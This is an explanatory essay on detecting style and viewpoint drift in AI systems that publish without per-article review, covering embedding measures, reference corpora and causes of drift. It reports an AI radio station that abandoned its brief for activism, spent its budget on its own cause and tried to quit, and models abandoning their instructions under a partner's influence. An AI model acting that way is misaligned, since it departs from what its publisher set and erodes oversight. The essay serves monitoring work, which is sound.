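# Detecting Style and Viewpoint Drift in AI Systems That Publish Continuously

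## What drift means for an AI that keeps publishing

Style and viewpoint drift is a lasting change in an AI system's published writing, away from the style and outlook its publisher first gave it. It concerns systems that publish news items, columns, encyclopedia entries or radio scripts for months without anyone approving each text. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes a trial in which four models started with the same instructions and became very different broadcasters. Ordinary editing is bad at catching drift because an editor reads one text at a time, and each text can look fine on its own.

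Drift is a departure from the brief, the written statement of style and viewpoint that the publisher gave the system. A brief need not be neutral. If a tenants' union runs a column meant to argue for tenants, and the column becomes politely balanced over three months, it has drifted, just as a neutral news service has when it begins to take sides.

### The parts of a continuing AI writer

The system is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and writes by making such predictions repeatedly. The model keeps nothing from one article to the next unless the software around it stores the material and supplies it again. Its writing therefore depends heavily on its context, the text it is given at the time. The context includes the brief, stored memory (notes, summaries and earlier articles that the software keeps between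 runs), and incoming material such as wire reports or council minutes. A publishing step then sends the finished text to readers, either immediately or after a person approves it.

*Autonomous Editorial Systems and Computational Investigation with Artificial Intelligence* (Banafea, 2026) describes a working example, the news service World Pulse Now. Its software collects articles from other outlets, adds each one to a stored story or starts a new story, and produces headlines, summaries and rankings from the stored material. People set the goals and operating limits but don't choose headlines or summaries at publication time. Over three days in January 2026, the system grouped 12 articles from seven news organisations into a single story. The paper is the developer's own account and does not measure whether the output kept to any style or viewpoint.

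The software around the model matters as well as the model itself. *Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) compared four agent designs, the programs that arrange how a model plans, searches, writes and revises, using the same model and tools for each. Each design attempted the same 50 journalism tasks once. The average number of steps per task ranged from 11.5 to 34.2, and the design accounted for 82% of the variance in steps, though this slightly overstates the effect because one design always takes exactly fifteen steps. Accuracy ranged from 70.6% to 84.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the design affects how the system works than that it affects the results. A publisher who replaces the surrounding software but keeps the model would still be wise to treat the system as a changed writer.

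An AI's memory can change while everything else, including its brief, stays the same. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising loses detail and can strengthen a preference. After a dozen rounds of summarising, a stored note such as "check developers' traffic estimates" might read "developers' traffic estimates are unreliable". Every later article on housing would then start from a different premise.

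### Embeddings, cosine similarity and the reference corpus

Measuring how texts change over time requires turning them into numbers. An embedding model does this by computing a list of numbers for each text, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) stresses that what counts as similar depends on the model's training. Most embedding models give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A style embedding comes from a model trained to capture how a text is written more than what it is about.

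The usual comparison between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose an approved article has the embedding (3, 4), and two new articles have (4, 3) and (5, 0). All three have length 5. The first new article's similarity to the approved one is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, and the second's is (3×5 + 4×0) / 25 = 0.60. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives distances of 0.04 and 0.40.

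The same cosine can mean different degrees of similarity under different embedding models, so 0.96 does not mean "96% the same". *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six embedding models with human ratings of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one model and 0.189 under another, yet all six models ranked the pairs about equally well. A publisher can therefore use cosines to see whether its output is moving further from a known starting point, as long as it keeps the same embedding model throughout and does not borrow another publisher's threshold.

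Detecting drift starts with a reference corpus, a fixed and documented collection of texts with which the monitor compares new output. It should contain texts that the publisher has approved as good examples of the brief in practice. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity among texts is meaningful only relative to a stated context, and the same is true of difference from a brief.

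The baseline needs to be fixed because a monitor that compares each week's output only with the previous week's would miss nearly all of a slow, steady drift. Suppose a column's average embedding turns two degrees a week, always in the same direction. Its cosine similarity to the previous week stays at 0.999, but after twenty weeks it has turned 40 degrees, and its similarity to the first week has fallen to 0.77.

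### Drift and its look-alikes

Drift is a lasting departure of the output from the brief that is larger than chance variation and not explained by a change of subject. Research on chatbots uses a similar idea. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes persona drift as a model gradually moving away from the personality its provider specified. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more cautiously, for an observable change in responses relative to matched reference contexts, and makes no assumption about whether the model has a lasting self. This caution suits publishing because readers see only the text.

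Ding and colleagues' procedure is also a good example of how to make comparisons. They copied the context of long programming sessions at several points and asked each copy a fixed set of questions. Because a long context might alter the answers whatever it contained, they also asked the model the same questions after filler text of equal length. In the main comparison, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points on a 0 to 3 scale of how well they kept to an assistant's usual manner. Often the change was already present at the earliest point measured and did not grow afterwards. Programming sessions are very different from newspaper columns, so this result doesn't predict how many models would drift when publishing. But the early onset is a reason to define drift to include sudden changes that last, as well as gradual ones.

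Chance variation is the easiest thing to mistake for drift. Language models normally choose among likely next words partly at random, so the same brief and press release can yield many different articles. The noise floor is the difference between two batches from the same unchanged system, and a change smaller than that is not evidence of drift. In *SPASM*, a method for simulating dialogues, Luo and Laban (2026) removed most of this problem when they tested for drift. They asked each simulated speaker a fixed set of questions before and during a conversation, turned off the random choice of words, and measured drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the earlier and later answers. A publication that leaves random word choice on has to measure the noise floor instead.

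To count as drift, a change must also last. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes a financial analysis system that slides from the language of risk to the language of opportunity without being instructed to. Rath's rule declares drift only when a stability index stays low for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The cases are simulated, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the reasoning behind the rule is sound. A system that publishes one cheerful report hasn't adopted a new editorial line, but it has if its reports stay cheerful for a whole quarter.

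A change of subject is harder to deal with. A month of flooding will fill a local news site with short, urgent sentences and quotations from emergency services, and almost any embedding will register the change. The obvious remedy is to compare these stories with approved flood stories, but a new subject can also cause drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations and found that the models stayed within their usual assistant range when discussing coding or writing, and strayed from it most in conversations involving therapy or philosophy. So a change in the news explains a shift only if the new articles still resemble what the system would write about that news when following its brief.

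Factual error is separate from drift. An article can give the wrong date for a council vote while keeping the right voice and outlook. Drift can also be severe in an article whose every sentence is accurate. But if the mistakes keep favouring the same side, they are evidence about viewpoint as well as accuracy.

Finally, a publisher may want the change. If the editor revises the brief in June to ask for shorter articles, June's output should differ from May's, and the reference corpus needs new examples to match. This change looks identical to drift in the measurements, so every revision of the brief needs a dated record. Approval covers only the change the publisher agreed to, so agreeing to a newer model because it is cheaper does not count as agreeing to a new voice.

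### Why style and viewpoint need separate measures

Style is how a text is written, including its sentence length, formality, punctuation and favourite constructions. Viewpoint is the positions a body of text takes, its framing, and its choice of subjects and sources. Either can drift while the other stays the same. A housing column might keep its calm, short sentences but stop quoting tenants and quote only landlords, which changes its viewpoint but not its style. Another column might keep all its positions but fill up with rhetorical questions and exclamation marks.

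Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, found evidence that different aspects of writing can change by different amounts. They followed 412 human authors over several years and had three language models write matching documents on the same topics. The models' vocabulary usually changed more from year to year, with the human's changing more in only 20% to 33% of the pairs, depending on the model. In meaning, the human's writing changed more in 75% to 85% of the pairs. Human writers drift too, and whether they or the models look steadier depends on which measure is used. This is only indirect evidence about style and viewpoint, because vocabulary is only part of style and meaning is broader than viewpoint.

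General-purpose embeddings are a poor measure of viewpoint. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that such models placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to a sentence with a dissimilar meaning in 99.27% of cases. A negation keeps the subject and nearly all the words, so "the council should approve the stadium" and "the council should not approve the stadium" may have similar embeddings. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) notes that related texts, even with opposite sentiments, typically have cosines within a band only 0.05 to 0.10 wide. A newspaper's average embedding could therefore shift less when it reverses its position on the stadium than when it covers a flood for a week.

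Text representations also do badly on style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 of them on a benchmark of stylistic tasks. The best style embedding scored 50.8 out of 100, and a leading general-purpose model scored 34.7. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) identified another weakness in style embeddings. Many learn by judging whether two texts share an author, and since authors tend to return to their favourite subjects, the embedding can end up responding to the subject.

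### An invented publication

The calculations use illustrative figures for an imaginary AI-written site. The site publishes 20 articles a day on local policy and has a reference corpus of 400 approved texts. Each day's articles get one drift score, which measures how far that batch lies from the reference corpus. While the system is known to be unchanged, the daily score averages 0.200, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its swings around the average) of 0.010.

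The average of 0.200 is not itself drift. New articles report new events and never match the approved texts exactly, so even a perfectly faithful system sits at some distance from them. What matters is a lasting rise above that level. Suppose one day scores 0.215. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, chance alone produces a day at least that high about once in fifteen. If the average over twenty days is 0.215, and the days are independent, the rise is nearly seven times the typical error of such an average, and chance stops being a serious explanation. (Running stories link one day to the next, so the true figure would be less dramatic.)

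The same arithmetic explains why an editor reading any one article wouldn't notice the drift. If the daily score is a plain average of 20 independent article scores, individual articles vary by about 0.045, three times the rise of 0.015.

For example, a system might publish an article on a proposed rise in parking charges before anyone has read it. The monitor compares the article's style and viewpoint, separately, with approved texts on similar subjects. It combines the results with those from the day's other 19 articles into a drift score of 0.234. If the publisher has already set the threshold at 0.230, the monitor raises an alarm. This could be a false alarm, so editors read the parking article and several others from recent days against the brief and the approved texts, and check whether the subjects or the brief have changed. They find that for two weeks the articles on charges have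 not mentioned what the money pays for, which the brief requires. The publisher then pauses automatic publication. The system keeps drafting, but a person must approve each article before it reaches readers.

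## Why the output moves over weeks and months

If a publisher's articles on parking charges stop mentioning what the money pays for, the editors need to know why before they can fix it. Clearing old articles out of the system's context should help if the model has been copying them, but not if the software has stopped sending the brief. The main possible causes are the system's own phrases returning through its context, summaries that leave out the brief, a change of model, a news story that dominates coverage, pressure from the audience, and retraining on the system's own output. Several of these probably occurred at once in a trial of four AI radio stations.

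### Four radio stations with one starting prompt

Andon Labs, a start-up that lets AI systems run small businesses, put four radio stations on air in December 2025. Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each ran one. The company described the results the following May in *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026). According to The Decoder, each model got the same starting prompt, $20, and control over the music, programming, money and contact with listeners. Each also had to find its own sponsors.

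Andon thought Gemini was the best presenter at first, warm and natural. After 96 hours it was pairing disasters with jokey songs. For example, it paired the Bhola cyclone, which killed 500,000 people, with Pitbull's "Timber". Then corporate jargon took over. Over four days, its use of the sign-off "Stay in the manifest" rose from 80 times a day to 229, and one template came to fill about 99% of sessions.

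Claude Haiku 4.5 turned to activism. After an immigration officer shot a person in Minneapolis, the station named the victim, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. By Andon Labs' count, daily uses of the word "accountability" rose from 21 to 6,383. The broadcasts also covered unions, strikes and the model's own working conditions, and at one point the model tried to quit. In a long broadcast on 4 March, it described the system as "designed to keep me performing" and directed listeners to immigration justice organisations.

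GPT's scripts stayed calm and slow throughout, and were closer to short stories than to radio. They mentioned an average of 1.3 real political entities a day and never more than 11, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. Grok's output did not reliably separate working notes from script, so mathematical typesetting code went on air, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post".

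Andon ran each model only once, so nobody knows whether a second Claude station would also have turned to activist content or a second GPT station would also have kept a calm tone. Andon calls Claude's fixation on the shooting "probably arbitrary" and thinks a different news cycle would have radicalised it around another cause. That's plausible, but testing it would require running several more Claude stations.

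Andon also changed models partway through, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the apparently steadier Opus 4.7 in April and introducing Grok 4.3 in May. A station's first and last months therefore don't show one system changing over time.

Another problem is that the raw word counts depend on how much a station talks. If Gemini had used its sign-off once per session and gone from 80 sessions a day to 229, the count would have nearly tripled without any change in style. Extra talk is unlikely to explain a rise from 21 to 6,383, but without the total number of words we can't tell how much the style changed. The 99% figure is better evidence because it is a share of the output.

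### The system's own phrases come back

A language model continues the text in its context, so a phrase that is common there becomes more likely in what the model writes next. If the software then adds the new article to the context for later ones, the phrase can spread further.

A simple model shows how far this can go. Let s be the share of a day's articles that contain some phrase:

s(tomorrow) = a + b × s(today)

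Here a is the share of articles that would contain the phrase without any copying, and b is the strength of the copying, between 0 and 1. The share settles at a / (1 − b). Suppose the invented local news site has a = 0.02 and b = 0.9. The phrase starts in one article in 50 and ends up in one in five, with half of the rise coming in the first week. If b is 0.97, the phrase ends up in two articles out of three, and half of the rise takes about 23 days. A small difference in copying can therefore determine whether a phrase stays occasional or appears in most articles, yet in both cases the share never rises by more than about two percentage points in a day.

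Some habits may be especially prone to this. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, suggests that features such as headings and numbered lists reinforce themselves because they narrow down what can sensibly follow. For example, a text with items one and two will probably get an item three. Mahapatra compared 13 models' output with human writing and found that, on average, about 20 of 24 stylistic features differed in frequency by more than 10%. This is good evidence that models have strong habits, but the comparison used separate outputs, so it did not test whether the habits grow from one text to the next.

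Debates between two copies of one model come closer to a test, because each copy keeps reading text in its own style. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* ran such debates for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics. Subtracting the topic's average embedding from each turn's embedding left mostly differences in how the models argued. All the debates started in roughly the same region of embedding space, and each model then moved towards a region of its own. The paper calls these regions attractors, by analogy with physical systems that settle into the same state from different starting points.

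The paper's main score for how well these regions are separated is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final turns and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final turns, and the paper counts any value above 1 as separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both groups, so the score exceeds 1 for any two groups that vary at all. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeat runs are more convincing, because each model ended up close to its earlier position when the researchers reran selected debates with different random seeds. The models also separated when they had no side to argue.

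Gemini's radio template looks like the result of the same process running for much longer. But no one ran a second Gemini station without its earlier scripts in context for comparison, so we can only guess that copying caused the template.

Some evidence also suggests that drift does not accumulate steadily. The early onset that Ding and colleagues found in programming sessions held up when they tracked one model, Claude Sonnet 5, through 57 sessions donated by 29 people. The shift in manner even shrank slightly after the first tenth of a session. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions caused shifts of similar size, so the presence of real working material seems to matter more than the session's exact history. The size of the shift is uncertain because the five judge models disagreed even about its average direction, though they agreed about which models shifted more.

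The programming sessions also don't cleanly test self-copying, because every model in the comparison of 23 read a transcript that Claude had written, so most were responding to another model's style. Together, the debates and the programming sessions suggest that a publisher should look for a shift soon after the context fills with working material and a slower growth of particular phrases.

### How the brief goes missing

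Engineers use the term "compaction" for summarising older context. If the software summarises the brief along with everything else, each round may lose some of it. Suppose every nightly summary has a 2% chance of dropping the rule that articles on charges must mention what the money pays for. If nothing restores the rule, there is about a 70% chance that it will be gone after 60 nights.

The experimental evidence on compaction is more reassuring than this arithmetic. Ding and colleagues measured the models' manner before and after each of the 169 compactions in the sessions they collected. On a scale from 0 to 3, the shift changed by an average of −0.03, within the ±0.08 range that they had decided in advance to treat as no real change. But they measured an assistant's general manner, and a compaction summary can keep that manner while losing the rule about charges.

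The software can also drop the brief altogether. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated Paul, a personal assistant that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of scheduled checks, Paul's replies began to treat "Paul" as somebody else. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive checks had gradually crowded out the persona, but the replies never changed in this way in 46 tests with the persona still in place, including an exact replay of the incident.

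The real cause was a software fault. Paul's description was part of the system prompt, the instructions that software places ahead of everything else in a model's context. The software sent the description when a session began but omitted it whenever the session resumed. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while the conversation history stayed intact.

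Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault in a test. Some sessions got the persona on every turn and others only on the first, and each went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 scheduled checks before a person's message arrived. Of the 40 sessions that got the persona only on the first turn, 37 failed in at least one way, such as treating Paul as a third party or not recognising the chat channel, while none of the 20 that got it on every turn failed. Failures were no more common after 15 checks than after one. In another 20 sessions, Fraile Navarro restored the persona when the person's message arrived, and none failed. In a further test, all five sessions went from treating Paul as a third party to speaking as Paul after the persona was restored.

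The history could sometimes make up for the missing instructions. When a session began with a conversation rich in details about Paul, and no scheduled check followed, none of 20 sessions lost the persona. Similarly, a column that has lost its brief might keep its voice for a while because good earlier columns are still in its context. The fault would then appear only when wire reports and other routine material replaced those columns.

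Many sessions that appeared to recover had not. After the user corrected the assistant, 13 of 37 affected sessions went back to normal conversation. But when Fraile Navarro asked recovered sessions "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 put Paul first, compared with all 17 sessions that had kept the persona throughout. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring scheme used for these counts after coders disagreed, though the original scheme also separated the two groups clearly. The study covers one model family and one software set-up, and it runs scheduled checks in quick succession that would normally be spread over a much longer period. Still, it gives publishers a good reason to log every request and check that it contains the full brief.

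Repeating instructions can restore the intended manner, at least in programming sessions. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens (words or pieces of words) that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it the desired format, and nearly every model returned close to the top score. The wording may not have mattered much, though. On new formatting tasks, a dummy exchange with the same structure but no reminder about identity worked just as well, and restating the instructions also restored the top score for manner.

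A publisher shouldn't copy that reminder, because it told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences. That would be a poor instruction for a music critic and wouldn't help a tenants' union. The publisher should instead resend the column's own brief in full. The study didn't test whether repeating a brief restores a viewpoint as well as a style.

### The publisher changes the model

Publishers replace models to save money, to get better results, or because the provider has withdrawn the old one. The brief stays the same, but the new model has different tendencies and responds differently to a long context.

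Given the same session, the 23 models in the programming study ranged from a slight move towards the usual assistant manner (−0.15 on the 3-point scale) to a full point away from it, though the full-point figure comes from a single measurement point. Anthropic's models alone ranged from almost no shift to 0.83. Newer models are not reliably steadier. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20, the largest figure in the study, while GPT-6 hardly shifted and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

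The radio station changed drastically when it switched to Grok 4.3. Only about 3% of the model's 5,404 messages contained anything for broadcast, although Andon thought those few sounded more human than before. Researchers have also tested model replacement directly, by changing the model under a fixed persona, so the evidence for this cause doesn't depend on the radio trial.

A new model should cause an abrupt change in the drift scores on a known date, unless the provider updated it without telling anyone, so it is one of the easier causes to identify. It can also be wrongly credited with fixing drift. If a publisher replaces the model after months of drift and clears its context on the same day, no one can tell which change helped.

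### One news story takes over

A system that chooses its own subjects can get stuck on one. Its notes from Monday mention a shooting, so on Tuesday it looks for developments in the story. By Friday most of its memory concerns the shooting, and it turns an item about bus fares into one about accountability. Each step is a reasonable editorial decision, and each article may be accurate.

Claude's activism fits this description well, and GPT's calm shows that a big news story doesn't have the same effect on every station. But the two stations used different models, and each was run only once. To show that the story caused the change, someone would have to run several copies of one station with the story and several without it. None of the experiments on context, memory or training did this, so the evidence for this cause comes from a single case.

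Drift differs from a change of subject in that a story's language also appears in coverage of unrelated subjects. A station that uses the word "accountability" more than four times a minute, all day, is almost certainly using it in all its other coverage too.

### The audience pushes back

Readers' letters, comments and phone calls also enter the context, and some of the people behind them want to change what the system publishes. The radio trial offers little evidence of this effect before May. Shimabukuro (2026), a secondary account written with help from ChatGPT, reports that the stations had almost no listeners until Andon publicised them that month. Thousands then tuned in, some tried to manipulate the presenters, and Andon added telephone access. Listeners are therefore very unlikely to have turned Claude into an activist over the winter. Andon's automated messages of encouragement,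 which the Claude station answered defiantly, may have had more influence.

Experiments with two models in conversation show that influence of this kind is possible. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, in which two copies of a chatbot were given different instructions, such as "always reply in French" and "always respond with lots of joy", and talked for eight rounds. At each round, the researchers replaced the real message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the instructions. On average over 200 conversations, the chatbot gradually stopped following its own instructions and began to follow its partner's, which it could only pick up from the partner's replies.

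Li and colleagues hypothesized that models drift from their instructions because of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when choosing the next word. The share of attention on the instructions held steady within each reply but fell from one reply to the next. This decline accompanied the drift but was not shown to cause it. Their main model, LLaMA2-chat-70B, is now several generations old, so the result matters mainly as the start of this line of research.

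The attractor study found that newer models influence each other too, though unequally. When two different models debated, their final turns were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. On a scale of movement towards the partner, 0 means a model ended where it would have with its own copy, and 1 means it ended where the partner would have. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Habits also spread. For example, Claude Haiku's partners started to comment more on the conversation itself.

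These debates are especially relevant to publications with a point of view, because the researchers told each model which side to argue. After each turn, the model filled in a questionnaire about its position. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards the middle whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. Grok held its position. A tenants' column that answers landlords' letters every week could soften in the same way, and a neutral editor might well mistake the change for an improvement. But a debating partner replies at every turn, and most columnists hear from their readers less often, so a system that answers callers live on air is a much closer match.

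### Training on the system's own archive

The causes so far change the context but not the model. A publisher can also retrain the model on its published archive, perhaps to make the house style more consistent. If the system wrote much of that archive, the new model learns the old model's patterns, and its articles then become training material for the next one.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran this loop for 20 generations. They trained a small model on human posts, then added the posts it wrote to a pool along with fresh human posts. Each later generation trained a fresh model on a sample from the pool, so any lasting change had to be passed on through the texts.

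The experiment on political viewpoint used tweets by US senators, in five mixtures that ranged from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. A larger language model rated the political lean of the output. Over the generations, the share of neutral tweets tended to rise and the shares of extreme ones to fall, while the tweets stayed mostly political. Output from strongly partisan mixtures on either side became less partisan. However, output from a moderately left-wing mixture moved further left, and output from a moderately right-wing one ended up on the left. A publisher therefore can't assume that retraining will always make its output more neutral.

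In a separate test on general tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when machine-written text made up one sixteenth of the new material in each generation. Losses grew as the share rose to a half, and then levelled off. Kovač and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter texts and found that the properties of one source rarely affected what the model wrote for another. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant effects crossed between sources. A publisher that retrains on its opinion columns might therefore see the columns drift while its news reports stay the same, so it should measure them separately.

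The models had 1 to 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so they were far smaller than the ones that ran the radio stations. Nobody edited or rejected their output between generations, whereas a publisher would. The experiment shows that the loop can shift a model's political viewpoint, but not how quickly it would do so in a newsroom.

### What the experiments establish

The evidence is strongest for a missing brief as a cause of drift, because Fraile Navarro both removed the persona and restored it. Removing it made failure likely but not certain, since a rich earlier conversation could sustain the persona. Restoring it worked in every session tested. Experiments also show that different models respond differently to the same context, that models adopt the style and sometimes the position of a conversation partner, and that retraining on generated text can shift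 a political viewpoint. None of these experiments used a working publication, and the conversation partners were other models, so the influence of a human audience is still only inferred.

The evidence on self-copying is mixed. Models do settle into their own habits when they talk to copies of themselves, but the evidence that they repeat a phrase more and more over months comes largely from Gemini's radio station. Repeated summarising could plausibly weaken a viewpoint over time, though the one large test of summaries found no effect on style. The only evidence that a news story can take over a system's output comes from Claude's station.

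The request log and the model's version number are therefore good places for an editor to start when investigating an alarm. Both take minutes to check, and they cover the two causes with the best experimental support. Testing whether a news story or a favourite phrase caused the drift takes longer, and usually means running a copy of the system without that story or phrase.

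## Building the reference corpus

A publisher can check the request log to see whether the software has stopped sending the brief, but it needs other texts for comparison to find out whether the articles have changed. It can use articles it has approved, the system's early output, texts that deliberately depart from the brief, and the system's answers to a fixed set of tasks. Each type helps the publisher answer a different question, so it's worth keeping all four and labelling them separately.

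### What each kind of reference can show

Approved exemplars are the only reference that connects the measurements to what the publisher asked for. But if people wrote all of them, even a system that does what the publisher asked will differ from the exemplars on its first day, because models have their own stylistic habits. Including some approved articles by the system makes the comparison fairer.

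Output from a launch period shows how the system wrote before it had much time to change. Because the reference articles share the model's habits with later ones, changes are easier to see. But if the system stopped following part of the brief on the first day, later articles will be compared against a reference that contains the same fault. Ding and colleagues found an early shift in programming sessions, so this is a real risk, and editors need to read the launch articles and remove the bad ones.

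Control charts, used in manufacturing quality control, offer some guidance on how long the launch period should last. They plot measurements against limits that mark the normal range. In *Number of points required*, a help page for charting software, the limits stay provisional until there are at least 12 points and then lock. Twenty days at the hypothetical local news site would supply 20 daily scores and 400 articles. That is probably enough to estimate ordinary variation, but a launch period in May would miss seasonal topics such as the council budget and snow.

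Contrast texts show which way the output has moved. A tenants' column might become friendlier or more hostile to landlords and be the same distance from the approved columns in both cases. Comparing it with columns from a landlords' association helps to distinguish the two. The association's columns also supply one end of a contrast axis, which is the line between the averages of two opposed groups of texts.

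Generic AI prose is a useful contrast for style, since a system that stops following its brief may fall back on the model's default style. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) presents a large free collection of AI-written text. In the English part, models continue 500 British texts from the first 500 words of each. Most of the collection therefore consists of attempts to imitate someone else's style, although one part reproduces ChatGPT's default persona. Its newest model, GPT-4.5, is now well out of date. A publisher would do better to give its current model the usual assignments without the brief and keep the results.

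A probe set holds the subject constant. For example, the system might get the same fictional press release about parking charges and the same invented complaint from a landlord every month. Rerunning identical prompts under unchanged conditions, as in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), measures how much the answers vary when nothing else has changed. Running the probes in both a copy of the live context and a clean context containing only the brief helps identify the cause of a change. If only the answers in the live context change, the cause is probably the stored memory or recent articles, but if both sets change, it is more likely the model.

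Probes can't show which subjects the system would have chosen, and a fixed list gradually becomes less like the real work. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, deals with the second problem by testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. Its simplest statistic is the share of requests that get a different kind of outcome after the update, such as a refusal instead of an answer. For a publisher, this statistic would catch a system that starts refusing to write about evictions, but not one that writes about them with a new slant.

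### Matching genre, length and subject

An editorial will look different from a news item even if the same system wrote both and followed its brief. The reference corpus therefore needs either the same mix of genres as the output or genre labels, so that the monitor can compare each piece with reference texts of the same genre.

Text length affects how similar texts appear when their embeddings are compared. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) measured how similar 20,000 comments were to one another when cut to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With the embedding model BGE, similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the comments got longer, although the writers and topics stayed the same. So if a site's articles get longer, they may look closer to the reference corpus, which could hide a real change.

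*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from 4,410 examples. It found that no single number in its embeddings was correlated with length strongly enough to change cosine similarity much. But it mostly tested the numbers one at a time, and small changes in hundreds of them can add up. Cutting the same comments to different lengths is a more direct test, so I would still match length.

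Longer articles also tend to cover more topics. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026), embeddings bunched together far more when researchers lengthened texts by joining different passages than when they repeated the same sentences. A 900-word roundup of five council decisions is therefore a poor match for a 900-word report on a single decision.

Matching by subject keeps a busy month of flood coverage from looking like drift, and it reduces the error when a style embedding responds to topic. It can also expose changes that an overall average hides. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild fall in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the fall, but one that tracked each topic separately did.

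Broad categories are usually better because narrow ones may contain too few texts. If a publisher divides 400 texts among ten subjects and four formats, each combination will have an average of ten texts, and some will have none. One long-running story shouldn't fill a category either. To prevent this, Milička and colleagues took only one sample from each source text when they built the Czech part of their collection.

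### Nautilus Compass and the form of contrast texts

Nautilus Compass, a monitoring tool for AI coding assistants, provides some evidence about how to write contrast texts. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes how it compares each user's prompt with short "anchor" texts. Positive anchors describe good working habits and negative anchors describe known mistakes. The score is

score = (average similarity to the 3 closest positive anchors) − (average similarity to the 3 closest negative anchors)

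The tool measures similarity as cosine similarity, and its averages give some anchors more weight than others. With equal weights, suppose the closest positive anchors have similarities of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.42, and the closest negative anchors have 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. The score is the positive average minus the negative average, or 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05, which is below the tool's alert threshold of −0.032. Lower scores are worse, unlike the drift scores at the invented site.

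Wang's first anchors were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", and they barely distinguished good prompts from bad ones. On 100 prompts that Wang had written, half good and half bad, the maxims had an AUC of 0.51. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good prompt gets a better score than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the maxims as first-person descriptions of specific tasks, closer in form to the prompts, raised the AUC to 0.79.

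Wang credits the grammatical form, but the new anchors were also much more concrete, and the experiment didn't separate the two. Some of the tool's later success is also less impressive than it looks. A better embedding model raised the AUC to 0.84, but a generic list of bad behaviours scored 0.75 with that model. Wang reached the final figure of 0.92 after adding anchors based on prompts the tool had got wrong, so that figure partly measures performance on the tool's own training material.

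Wang reports an AUC of 0.83 on held-out prompts from real coding sessions, which were not used to write the anchors. The labels came from an AI judge, Gemini Flash, so the figure measures agreement with another model. The abstract includes the figure, but Wang writes in the section on this test that the results will follow later. Wang also built the product, and its page, *nautilus-compass*, advertises both the 0.83 and a hosted version.

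The tool scores what users ask, not what a system publishes, so these figures don't predict how well it would detect drift in a newspaper. The lesson about the form of reference texts is still useful. Sentences copied from the brief, such as "argue for tenants but quote landlords fairly", make poor reference texts for a column. Whole columns that follow that instruction well, and whole columns that fail to, are much better.

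### Holding texts out, and the split-half benchmark

If the monitor scores an article that is in the reference corpus, it compares the article partly with itself and underestimates the distance. The publisher therefore needs to hold out some approved texts. The invented site could use 300 of its 400 texts as the reference and score the other 100 in five batches of 20, to learn how far faithful articles normally are from the reference texts. It should hold out all the articles on a story together, because two reports on the same planning dispute share names and phrases.

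Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar idea to judge how well models imitate human style. They split each human text in two, gave a model the first part, and compared its continuation with the real second part. For English, they placed each passage on six dimensions, such as narrative against non-narrative, using 67 features of vocabulary and grammar. The score on each dimension is

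b = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / SE of (human second part − human first part)

SE is the standard error, the uncertainty in an average. Human writing varies more within a text on some dimensions than on others, so dividing by SE puts all six dimensions on one scale. The overall score is the distance from zero to the point whose coordinates are the six values of b.

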